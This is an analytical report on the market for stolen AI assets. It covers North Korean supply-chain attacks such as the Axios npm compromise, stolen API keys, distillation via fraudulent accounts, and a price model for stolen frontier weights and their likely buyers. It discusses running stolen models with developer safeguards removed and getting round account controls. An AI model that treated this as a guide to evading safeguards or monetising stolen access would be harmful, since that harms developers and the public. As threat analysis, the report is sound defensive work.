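In March 2026 a North Korean group used Axios to gain access to far more computers than it could have reached through fake interviews. Axios is free software that helps programs send and receive data over the web, and programmers all over the world build it into their products. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that hackers took over the account of someone who maintains Axios and added malware to two new versions, which stayed available for about three hours on 31 March.

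People and automated systems download Axios more than 100 million times a week, or an average of about 1.8 million times every three hours, though many of them would have received an older, clean version. The malware let the hackers control an infected computer remotely, see its files and run other programs on it, so they could have searched it for API keys.

Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that has hacked for money since at least 2018. The evidence is fairly strong, since they found both an updated version of malware the group had used before and links to servers from its earlier operations.

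OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was one of the companies affected. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process downloaded and ran the infected version of Axios while preparing the company's Mac applications. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

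OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and told its Mac users to update their applications by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or its intellectual property, and said its API keys were not affected. The cause was a setting that let the process accept new versions of outside software as soon as they came out.

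SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many victims, and nothing suggests that the hackers targeted it specifically. But an ordinary mistake with a free software component let code from a group that steals for North Korea run inside a frontier AI developer's systems. A group that wanted to attack an AI company could look for the same mistake.

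At about the same time as the axios attack, a different group attacked LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to different AI models. Attacking such a program is an obvious way to steal AI keys. Larsen and colleagues attribute the LiteLLM attack to UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, which used what it stole for extortion. They do not connect that group with North Korea.

They estimated that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating after the two groups' attacks. They expected criminals to use them for further attacks through software suppliers, break-ins at online services, extortion and cryptocurrency theft, but did not list reselling AI access. A credential that opens a cryptocurrency company's cloud account is worth more for stealing the company's coins than for running a chatbot, so the hackers would presumably try to steal the coins first.

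### Whether North Korea resells AI access

None of these reports documents North Korea reselling AI access. They show that its hackers steal credentials from programmers, including secrets from AI tools, and that other criminals have a working market for such credentials. That North Korea sells in this market is an inference. Muncaster quotes Google as seeing "a diverse set" of criminal groups in the trade, without naming a North Korean one.

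The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A North Korean hacker could sell keys in bulk to a mixer run by someone else. The victim's investigators would see requests from the mixer and might never learn who supplied the keys. Many of the resellers are in China, where North Korea already has brokers and access to bank accounts, so the payment would not have to cross a public blockchain.

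If such sales happen, they are probably small and opportunistic. Some of the people behind Contagious Interview may already be selling keys that they picked up while stealing other things and have no use for, but TraderTraitor has much less reason to do so.

Researchers could test whether North Korea sells stolen keys by putting a working key with a low spending limit on a computer that looked like a programmer's, letting Contagious Interview's malware take it, and watching who used it. Requests arriving through a known mixer would be good evidence of a sale. Requests for help with fake recruiters' messages, from servers that the hackers had used before, would suggest that North Korea had kept the key for itself. AI companies could do something similar with keys they know were on infected computers, since they already record where requests come from. One key would prove little, because someone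 else might have stolen it too, but a few dozen with the same history would be convincing.

Regular transfers from a mixer to a cryptocurrency address that analysts already link to North Korea would show that North Korea was selling keys and how much it earned. If the police seized a mixer's accounts, they could also see what it pays suppliers per key, which is the most important number missing from any estimate of what a thief could earn. CryptoCore, North Korea's second most successful group of cryptocurrency thieves, took about $82 million in the 21 months to September 2025, or $47 million a year. If a mixer paid North Korean suppliers even a quarter of that yearly amount, API keys would be a real source of income for the state.

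## What stolen frontier weights would be worth

Nobody has published a price for stolen frontier weights. Any estimate has to start from the buyer's alternatives, and can also draw on the prices hackers have asked for other property of AI companies.

### Training cost and sale price

Writers on AI policy have often valued stolen weights by what the developer spent to train them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for governments to approve frontier models before companies train them, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". RAND's researchers were more careful in their 2024 report, writing that a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost in "some (though not all) cases" (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024).

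Some of the highest valuations come from people with a financial interest in AI security. *AI Security Priorities*, which said weights could be worth billions, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit if developers followed the paper's advice. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias from this conflict of interest.

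The cheapest alternative that is good enough for a buyer's purpose limits what they will pay a thief for the weights. Most buyers have cheaper alternatives than training the same model from scratch. They can download a free model, pay to use the original, train their own model on its outputs, or wait a few months. Training cost would set the price only for a buyer who had none of these options.

Some buyers might pay more than the model cost to train. A government without the chips or engineers to train a frontier model at any price would judge the price only by what the model let it do. But a buyer with too few chips to train a model may also have too few to run it.

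### How soon a free model catches up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale to find, for each open-weight model, the date on which a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

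A thief would care more about a smaller number in the same data, the 64 days between Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's publication of Kimi's weights on 4 November. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and took two months to find a buyer would have been ready to sell at about the time a free model of the same standard appeared.

The gap varies a good deal by model. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to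 questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a buyer would notice in use.

The three-month lead is also an average over many tests, and the lead on any one task could be much longer or shorter. A buyer who wanted a model just for finding flaws in software, for example, would care only about its lead on that task.

On some measures, the free model already scored higher than most of the models a thief might have stolen. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on another index in October, two points above Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5.

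If the developer already sells access to a model, a stolen copy also has to compete with the original. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which Willison says is half the price of Opus 5.5. At $20 per million, $40 million would buy two trillion tokens from Anthropic, without theft or a data centre. A buyer who can open an account, under a real name or a false one, needs the weights only for what the developer will not sell, including use of the model unobserved, without the risk of losing the account, and with the safeguards removed.

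Distillation is another alternative to buying stolen weights. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven China-based labs of using fake accounts, networks of intermediaries and other people's recorded conversations with Claude to gather training material. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but if the accusation is broadly right, developers can already get some of a rival's abilities this way.

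### Hardware and running costs

A buyer of stolen weights also needs computers to run them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives that model's size as three trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up six terabytes, which would fill thirty chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. The weights are commonly compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. They would then take up 1.5 terabytes and need eight such chips, which fit in a single server. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so Kimi is only a rough guide to what a stolen model would need.

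A buyer could therefore get one copy running without a large data centre. Heavy use costs much more, even for a company that owns its model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest argument that running costs reduce the value of stolen weights. He notes that developers can improve a model's answers by using more computing to train it, or by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling. The developer pays for training once, and a thief gets the benefit free, but whoever runs the stolen model has to pay for inference on every question.

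Ord then considers what would happen if training stopped growing at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while developers used 100 times as much computing on each answer. The theft would save the buyer only the cost of training a GPT-4. According to figures Ord takes from Epoch AI, that cost has been falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, it would fall from $78 million, the estimate RAND cited, to about $5 million after two years. A buyer who used the model on a scale close to a leading developer's would then spend far more on running it than the developer had spent on training it.

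The second part of Ord's argument, that the buyer has to pay for inference, is stronger than the first because it holds whether or not training has reached a plateau. The first part depends on the plateau, which Ord described as a possibility when unnamed employees of the leading laboratories were reporting modest gains from larger training runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, and if training accounts for much of the improvement, the theft saves the buyer more than it would in Ord's scenario.

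Ord also points out that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount of computing on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. A buyer with a narrow purpose, such as a spy agency that wanted answers to a few hundred difficult questions, might therefore manage with modest hardware, but a company that hoped to serve millions of customers could not. A buyer who already owns enough chips to run an open-weight model of similar size would have almost no extra cost, because it could replace that model with the stolen one.

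### Support, updates and the risk of being traced

A buyer of stolen weights gets one version, while Anthropic's customers get new models as they come out. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 had surpassed both by December. To keep up, a buyer would need the thief to break into Anthropic again every few months, and Anthropic might by then know about the first theft.

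The buyer also needs software that can run the model. Developers of open-weight models usually provide it, as Meta does with Llama, but the developer of a stolen closed model will not, and the model's design may be unfamiliar. Good engineers could probably write the missing software, but each week they spent on it would use up some of the lead the buyer had paid for.

Banerjee raises the risk that a stolen model's developer could recognise it. A buyer who keeps the model private to avoid this can profit only by using it. The buyer also bears most of the risk of arrest, since the police cannot easily reach a hacker in Pyongyang.

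Sellers elsewhere have less protection. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men in Western Australia whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP, the group that attacked the AI software LiteLLM in March, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The police, who worked with the FBI, say the group broke into more than 1,000 organisations. A seller's arrest also puts buyers at risk, because the seller's records may identify them.

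### Two problems of selling information

TeamPCP's earlier attempt to sell an AI company's secrets shows why they are hard to sell. In May 2026, the group advertised about five gigabytes of internal code from Mistral, a French AI developer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the code was supposedly for training, testing and running models. The group asked for $25,000, said the price was negotiable, promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. It also invited Mistral to make an offer. Mistral confirmed a break-in but said it had not affected its core code.

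A buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. TeamPCP offered no samples in its advertisement, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. The group listed file names and told buyers to check its identity against its earlier attacks and forum posts, so they had to rely on its reputation.

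Weights are slightly better than code in this respect, because a seller can demonstrate a model without handing over the files. But a demonstration proves only that the seller has access to the model. If the public can buy access to it, the seller might be passing the buyer's questions to an ordinary account, perhaps using a stolen API key. A buyer who did receive the files still couldn't be sure that nobody had altered the model or hidden malware in them. North Korea's hackers are known for sending people files that contain malware.

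North Korea would also find it harder than TeamPCP to rely on its reputation when selling. Its government denies nearly all of its thefts, and buyers would struggle to tell a hacker who claimed to work for it from a fraudster. It might do better with people who already know it, such as brokers who have handled its cryptocurrency.

The other problem is that the seller keeps a copy, so a buyer can't check a promise that the sale is exclusive. The buyer can resell the files too. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum on 17 September 2026. Mistral denied that anyone had broken in again. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the code on sale looked a lot like the code from May. If it was the same code, anyone who had paid for exclusive ownership in the spring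 no longer had it.

Stolen bitcoin has neither problem.

### A ceiling on the price

These considerations can be combined into a rough upper limit on what a sensible buyer would pay:

**q × (L × g − h)**

Here *q* is the buyer's confidence that the files are genuine, from 0 to 1. *L* is the number of months that the model is better than anything else the buyer could use, and *g* is what each of those months is worth to the buyer. *h* is the cost of running the model over the whole period, counting only spending that the buyer would not have made anyway.

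As an invented example, suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the files are genuine (*q* = 0.5), would gain $50 million a month from the model and would have to spend $40 million to run it (*h*). With a lead of three months, a genuine model is worth 3 × $50 million − $40 million = $110 million, and the buyer should pay at most half of that, $55 million. With a lead of nine months, the ceiling is $205 million. Tripling the lead almost quadruples the ceiling because the running cost stays the same. If the buyer rented computers by the month, *h* would grow with the lead and the ceiling would rise less.

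The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling with a 3-month lead | Ceiling with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $55 million | $205 million |
| The buyer is 90% sure the files are genuine | $99 million | $369 million |
| The sale takes two months | $5 million | $155 million |
| The buyer must pay to run the model before finding out if it is genuine | $35 million | $185 million |
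| A rival also gets a copy, which halves the monthly gain | $17.5 million | $92.5 million |

Delay reduces a stolen model's value most when its lead is short. Two months of negotiation would remove almost all of the value in the first column, but only a quarter in the second. A thief with an ordinary frontier model would have to sell it within weeks, whereas launderers can spend months on stolen bitcoin and lose little unless its price falls.

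The last row also shows why selling a second copy may not earn the thief more. If two rivals each expect the other to get the model, together they would pay at most $35 million for a three-month lead, less than one buyer would pay for sole ownership. The thief would earn the most by promising the first buyer exclusivity and then selling to a second, so the first buyer should not believe the promise. Selling twice works better if the buyers aren't competitors, because one buyer's copy doesn't reduce the model's value to the other.

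The sale price could be well below the ceiling. If only one buyer is interested and the model is losing value every week, the buyer can offer much less and wait. A buyer who feared being caught would also have a lower ceiling. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing $300 million through sanctions, another invented figure, would reduce it by $30 million.

The few real asking prices are far lower. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for the Mistral code, less than a two-thousandth of $55 million. Hackread reports that the group also asked $95,000 for 3,800 internal code repositories from GitHub, a company that stores software for programmers. That is $25 per repository, compared with about $56 for the Mistral code. The sellers were in a hurry and were offering code, not the weights of a leading model, and nobody has shown that anyone paid these prices. But the prices suggest that what hackers steal from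 technology companies can be very cheap on criminal forums, whatever it cost to produce.

Even with the invented figures, a sale of stolen weights would bring in far less than the Bybit theft. A sale at $55 million would bring in slightly more than CryptoCore steals in a year, and one at $205 million would come to about a seventh of the Bybit theft. For a single sale to match Bybit with a nine-month lead and the same *q* and *h*, the model would have to be worth about $330 million a month to the buyer, and few organisations could gain that much from a model they had to hide.

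### Models that developers have not released

Nobody outside the company can rent an unreleased model or train another model on its outputs, so the buyer has worse alternatives and a higher monthly gain. The lead is also longer. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and free models match it three months after release, a thief who took it at the start could sell a nine-month lead. In the invented example, the longer lead raises the ceiling from $55 million to $205 million, even if the monthly gain stays the same.

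The index that puts Kimi three months behind is therefore of little use for judging these models. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only. The report is based largely on insiders' accounts and does not give the lead in months, so it cannot be used to set *L*. If it is right, though, the models most worth stealing are internal ones without public scores.

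It also implies that withholding a model for safety reasons makes a stolen copy more valuable. Banerjee expects that a developer whose unreleased model was stolen would put its best model on sale and undercut the thief. That might end the thief's advantage over an ordinary competitor, but a developer that had withheld the model because it was dangerous could hardly do the same. The stolen copy would then keep its lead until another developer caught up.

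Other things would lower the price. A model stolen before it was finished might perform much worse than the final version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with further training, which made it considerably better at coding and other tasks. The newest models may also be the most expensive to run. Few outsiders would know what an unreleased model could do, so the seller would have to convince the buyer that it was worth having. Results better than any public model's would be persuasive, but the buyer would still not know whether the seller had the weights or only temporary access to the model.

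Applied to weights, the five conditions for saleable loot give a mixed picture. As before, the scores are judgements.

| Condition | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Can be moved | Yes: the files are large but can be copied | Yes, in the same way |
| Buyer can check it | Partly: the seller may only be reselling access | Partly: strong results persuade, but there is no original to compare |
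| Buyers at scale | Doubtful: most have cheaper alternatives | Doubtful: few could use it, but each might pay much more |
| Keeps its value | For two or three months, perhaps longer | Until a rival catches up or the developer releases it |
| Owner cannot cancel it | Yes: nobody can recall a copy | Yes: nobody can recall a copy |

Stolen weights meet the last condition best because their owner can't recall them, while API keys and compute credits fail it. But that advantage matters little without a buyer, and a free model can destroy most of a copy's value.

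### The record up to December 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public in the following year, although hackers did take a smaller proprietary model from the healthcare organisation that SiliconANGLE described.

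Several incidents in 2026 came close, in some respects, to a theft of weights. Outsiders gained access to Mythos in April, according to Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, but using a model on its developer's computers does not give anyone its weights. In September security researchers, with help from Claude Opus 5, combined two flaws to get into the accounts of OpenAI employees and from there into the company's internal code. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Comment Claude Opus 5 a aidé des chercheurs à accéder aux dépôts*, describes this as a research team's work, not a criminal theft, but it still shows that outsiders could get far into a frontier developer's systems.

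The incident with the clearest criminal motive was at Fireworks, an American company that provides AI systems and computing to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known group that hacks for money was behind the first of two break-ins in October. In the second, hackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks has not said that this included any model's weights, though hackers who break into a company like this could at least look for them.

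The nearest known North Korean case is smaller. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over the IT worker scheme. Prosecutors said that some of the workers had gained access to source code and sensitive data, including export-controlled technical data, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. They did not describe a trained model or say that anyone had sold the material. The case shows that the IT workers can get into a company that works on AI and will take what they find there.

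The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is weak evidence about how often thieves succeed, partly because a government that bought a copy would keep it secret. It is better evidence that no open market exists, because a seller who wanted many buyers would have to advertise, as TeamPCP did, and researchers who watch criminal forums would probably notice.

### What would settle the price

A single documented sale would be better evidence of what stolen weights are worth than any formula. Police who seize a hacker's messages or a broker's accounts may find what someone paid, or what a buyer offered in a deal that failed. Even a rejected offer would help, since it would show how much the buyer deducted for the risk of a fake. In the TeamPCP case, investigators could already check whether anyone paid the $25,000 asked for the Mistral code, which would help show whether such asking prices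 reflect what buyers will pay.

Developers have the data needed to measure the lead. If they published the dates on which their internal models first reached given scores, even a year late, anyone could compare those dates with the arrival of free models and calculate *L* for a model stolen before its release. A four-month lead would support the sceptics, but an 18-month lead would mean the most valuable models are worth several times more than estimates based on public comparisons.

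A developer could measure the buyer's costs by giving a team of outside engineers the weights of a retired model, without the software or documentation, under secure conditions. The time and money the team spent getting the model working would replace the guess for *h*. If good engineers needed three months, a thief could get almost nothing for an ordinary released model. If they needed a weekend, the price would depend mainly on how far ahead the model was and whether a buyer believed it was real.

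## Who might buy, and what North Korea has sold before

North Korea has offered stolen data to criminals, demanded ransoms from companies it robbed, and has sold weapons to other governments for decades. Nobody has publicly documented a North Korean sale of model weights, API keys or compute credits, so any list of likely buyers must be inferred from those older trades and from what each buyer could get more cheaply elsewhere.

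### Stolen data and ransoms

In 2024 North Korean hackers tried to sell stolen data to members of Stormous, a Russian-speaking gang that extorts companies. According to the MSMT, they offered material from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish healthcare group, an Austrian jet charter company and an unnamed American company. One seller used an alias that investigators link to Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean group whose parent agency the MSMT could not confirm.

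The MSMT writes that North Korea "profits" from selling data, access to networks and ways of exploiting software flaws. But its only example is the offer to Stormous, and it cites no price and no sign that the gang bought anything. The choice of customer also suggests weak demand, because foreign intelligence services would have more use for NASA's data than a gang of extortionists, and hackers who could reach such a service would presumably have tried it first.

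Moonstone Sleet also stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company in 2024 and tried to sell it back for 100 bitcoin. That was worth about $4 million to $11 million, depending on the month, or less than 1 percent of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole that year. The MSMT does not report a payment.

North Korean hackers' known ransoms are smaller still. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 brought in about $140,000. A Kansas hospital paid about $100,000 in 2021 after an attack that American prosecutors later blamed on Andariel, and American agencies recovered the money. The MSMT says that Andariel uses extortion to cover its own running costs, such as renting servers. Ransoms of this size would suit that purpose but would add almost nothing to the country's income.

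More recently, North Korean groups have worked with established ransomware gangs. Since at least February 2025, Moonstone Sleet has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang that lets outsiders use its software, usually for a share of the ransom. Andariel used ransomware from another gang, Play, in an attack between May and September 2024. Play does not openly offer its software to outsiders, so the MSMT infers that the two groups probably cooperated.

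These partnerships put North Korea in contact with people who know how to extort companies. They may also help hide who receives the money. American sanctions forbid payments to North Korea, and a victim who would never knowingly pay the country might pay Qilin. But North Korea was Qilin's customer, which is only weak evidence that the gang would buy anything from it.

### Arms sales to governments

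North Korea has been far more successful at selling weapons. Since the 1980s it has supplied ballistic missiles or missile technology to Iran, Syria, Egypt, Pakistan and Yemen, among others, and its sales to Russia are now worth billions of dollars. North Korea has continued this trade despite UN sanctions that forbid all of it.

Some of those customers also bought the knowledge to make their own missiles. Iran based its Shahab-3 missile on a North Korean design, and American intelligence concluded that North Korea helped Syria build the nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Designs and expertise are like model weights in that the seller still has them after a sale, so North Korea has already found governments willing to pay for something it could also sell to their rivals.

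Buyers could also offer goods instead of money. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, acknowledged in 2005 that the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials suspected that the centrifuges were part of an exchange for missiles, which Pakistan denied. A government that could not pay $100 million for a model might offer oil, air defence equipment or missile parts instead, and analysts who watch the blockchain would not see the trade.

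Experienced salespeople at North Korea's arms exporters could help the hackers find buyers. The RGB also controls Green Pine Associated Corporation, an arms exporter that the UN once held responsible for about half of North Korea's weapons exports. Another exporter, the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, already takes part in deals that use cryptocurrency, according to the MSMT. It is unknown whether either company has offered stolen data to a customer.

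A stolen AI model would be harder to sell than a missile. A foreign army can inspect a missile and test-fire one from the batch, and the rest will be useful for decades. Arms deals can take months or years to negotiate, and in that time a free model might match the stolen one. The arms trade shows that North Korea can reach governments, agree on a price and deliver under sanctions, but not that those governments would want AI from it.

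### Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies have the engineers and computers to use a stolen model, and some of them want what American models can do. The evidence of that interest is mainly accusations that they distilled American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

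The US government followed in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, issued a warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six companies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

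*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, which covers computer security, the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Scale alone is weak evidence of a government policy, because competing companies could all have adopted a cheap method without instruction from Beijing.

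Beijing rejects the accusations. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, and the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies. Beijing had made a similar charge against US companies in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

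The two governments disagree mostly about whether the practice is legitimate and how much it has contributed to China's progress. Neither has published a measurement of that contribution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that Anthropic's figures do not show how widespread the practice is in China's AI industry.

If the accusations are broadly right, there is demand for the abilities of American models, and a company can meet some of it cheaply. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At $20 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost $640,000. The developer must also pay for the text it sends and for training its own model. Still, the output would cost about 1 percent of $55 million, the ceiling on the price of a model's weights estimated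 earlier from an invented example.

The accused companies apparently try to save money even on these amounts. Chan reports that, according to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They might therefore buy stolen API keys, which resellers in China already offer at a discount. But North Korea would have earned only $320,000 if it had supplied all the access in the example at half price.

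A company distilling a model could do more with its weights than with an account. It could ask unlimited questions without losing accounts. It could also see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which teaches another model more than the chosen words alone. It could keep the stolen model on a private server as a teacher and publish only the model it had taught, so the original developer would have no public copy of the stolen model to test.

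Buying stolen weights would be much riskier than distillation, though. A company that uses false accounts to distill a model breaks the provider's terms of use and may lose the accounts. One that knowingly bought stolen weights from North Korea would be dealing in stolen trade secrets with a country under UN sanctions. Chan notes that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have been gaining users in the United States. Their developers could lose those customers, along with access to American chips and cloud services, for a lead of a few months.

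A Chinese intelligence agency would have less to lose commercially, and might pass a model on to a favoured company. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that capabilities extracted from American models by distillation could reach China's military and intelligence services. But China has its own hackers and might need North Korea only if they had failed. In exchange for a model, it could go easier on the Chinese brokers who launder North Korea's cryptocurrency, and North Korea might value that more than cash.

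### The chip rule and the price of alternatives

US limits on access to computing power could make stolen weights more attractive to Chinese companies. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get access to Nvidia chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

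Stolen weights would save such a company the computing needed to train a model of that standard, and the rule makes that computing scarcer. The company would still need chips to run the model. Moonshot had too few chips to serve its own customers in July, so it could hardly offer a second large model to the public, but it could use a stolen model for its own research with far fewer chips.

The rule might also raise the price other buyers would pay. Moonshot publishes the best of the free models that would compete with a stolen one. If it released them half as often, a stolen model would keep its lead over free models for longer.

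A successful crackdown on distillation would also make stolen weights more valuable, by removing a cheap alternative to theft. That may not happen soon. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan would worry Chinese developers much. Both measures give developers another reason to protect their weights, though raising the value of stolen weights doesn't by itself make either measure a mistake.

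### Russia, Iran and other governments

Russia is the easiest government for North Korea to sell to. The two countries signed a defence treaty in 2024, North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia against Ukraine, and Russia already buys large quantities of North Korean arms. North Korea would not need a new broker to sell it a stolen AI model. Russia is also under heavy Western sanctions, so the threat of more would deter it less than it would a Chinese company with American customers.

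Russia's need for the model is less obvious. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a thief that could not compete with OpenAI in selling access, because it lacks the chips. But a Russian intelligence agency would need only enough chips for its own use. A single server can run a compressed model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size, and Russia can probably obtain a few such servers despite the export controls. The agency could use the model to look for flaws in foreign software or to read captured documents, without an American company seeing its prompts.

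Russia could do much of this with Kimi, which is free. It also has some of the world's most capable hackers, who broke into several US government departments in 2020 through an update to SolarWinds software. Russia would therefore have little reason to pay North Korea for most released models. North Korea would be more likely to sell it an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, particularly if Moscow could pay in oil or military technology.

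Iran has an even longer history of buying from North Korea, going back to missiles for its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In 2021 a UN expert panel, citing one member state, reported that the two countries had resumed work together on long-range missiles. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in 2025, so Iran too has relatively little to lose. But it has less money than Russia, and probably fewer chips. It might want a model for the same hacking and intelligence work, but would find it harder to outbid other buyers.

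Richer governments with large data centres could run a stolen frontier model, but they make poor customers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, can buy access to American models legally, and its data centres depend on American chips that the US government licenses. It also has a grievance against the seller, because its government's data was part of the offer to Stormous.

The governments most willing to deal with Pyongyang are mostly short of chips, while those with plenty of chips have better suppliers and more to lose. China is the main exception, because it has the computing power and has long tolerated North Korean business.

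### Criminal groups

Criminals already buy stolen access to AI, and they have good reason to prefer it to stolen weights. When a reseller uses a stolen API key, the victim pays for the computing. A reseller who bought stolen weights would have to pay for the chips while competing with rivals who use stolen keys, and would also need engineers to keep the model running and a data centre willing to host it.

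Criminals who hack companies are more plausible buyers, because a gang can use a model without serving thousands of customers. It could run the model on one rented server, with the developer's safeguards removed, and use it to search for software flaws or write malware. Free models can already help with this work, so the gang would want a stolen one only if it was clearly better at hacking. A restricted model such as Claude Mythos might be.

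Ransomware gangs' income limits what they could pay for a stolen model. Chainalysis counted about $814 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2024. If every gang had put a tenth of its income toward buying one model, together they would have raised about $81 million. Such a joint purchase seems very unlikely, because gangs distrust one another and any of them could resell the files.

Asking prices for other stolen technology are much lower. TeamPCP wanted at least $50,000 for GitHub's internal code, according to The Hacker News (2026), or $95,000, according to Hackread. Either sum would be trivial for North Korea.

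### The victim as buyer

A hacker who sells a stolen model back to its developer does not need to find a buyer with the chips to run it, explain what it can do or prove that the files are complete. The developer can recognise its own model at once. It may also value the model more than anyone else does, because a leak could drive away customers and help every competitor.

A developer that paid the hackers would have to trust their promise to delete what they stole. It couldn't verify that they had deleted every copy, whereas a company whose only copy of a file has been encrypted can test whether the key it buys works. TeamPCP said of the GitHub code, "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end". It also insisted that the offer was "not a ransom", and threatened to publish the code for free if nobody bought it.

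How much a developer should pay depends on how far the payment reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose, in an invented example, that a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and that paying would lower the chance of a leak from 80 percent to 30 percent. That 50-point reduction would be worth up to $500 million, more than any outside buyer would pay in the earlier examples. If the developer expected the thief to act the same way with or without the payment, paying would be worth nothing. North Korea could earn more by taking the ransom and then selling the weights elsewhere, which is a strong reason not to trust it.

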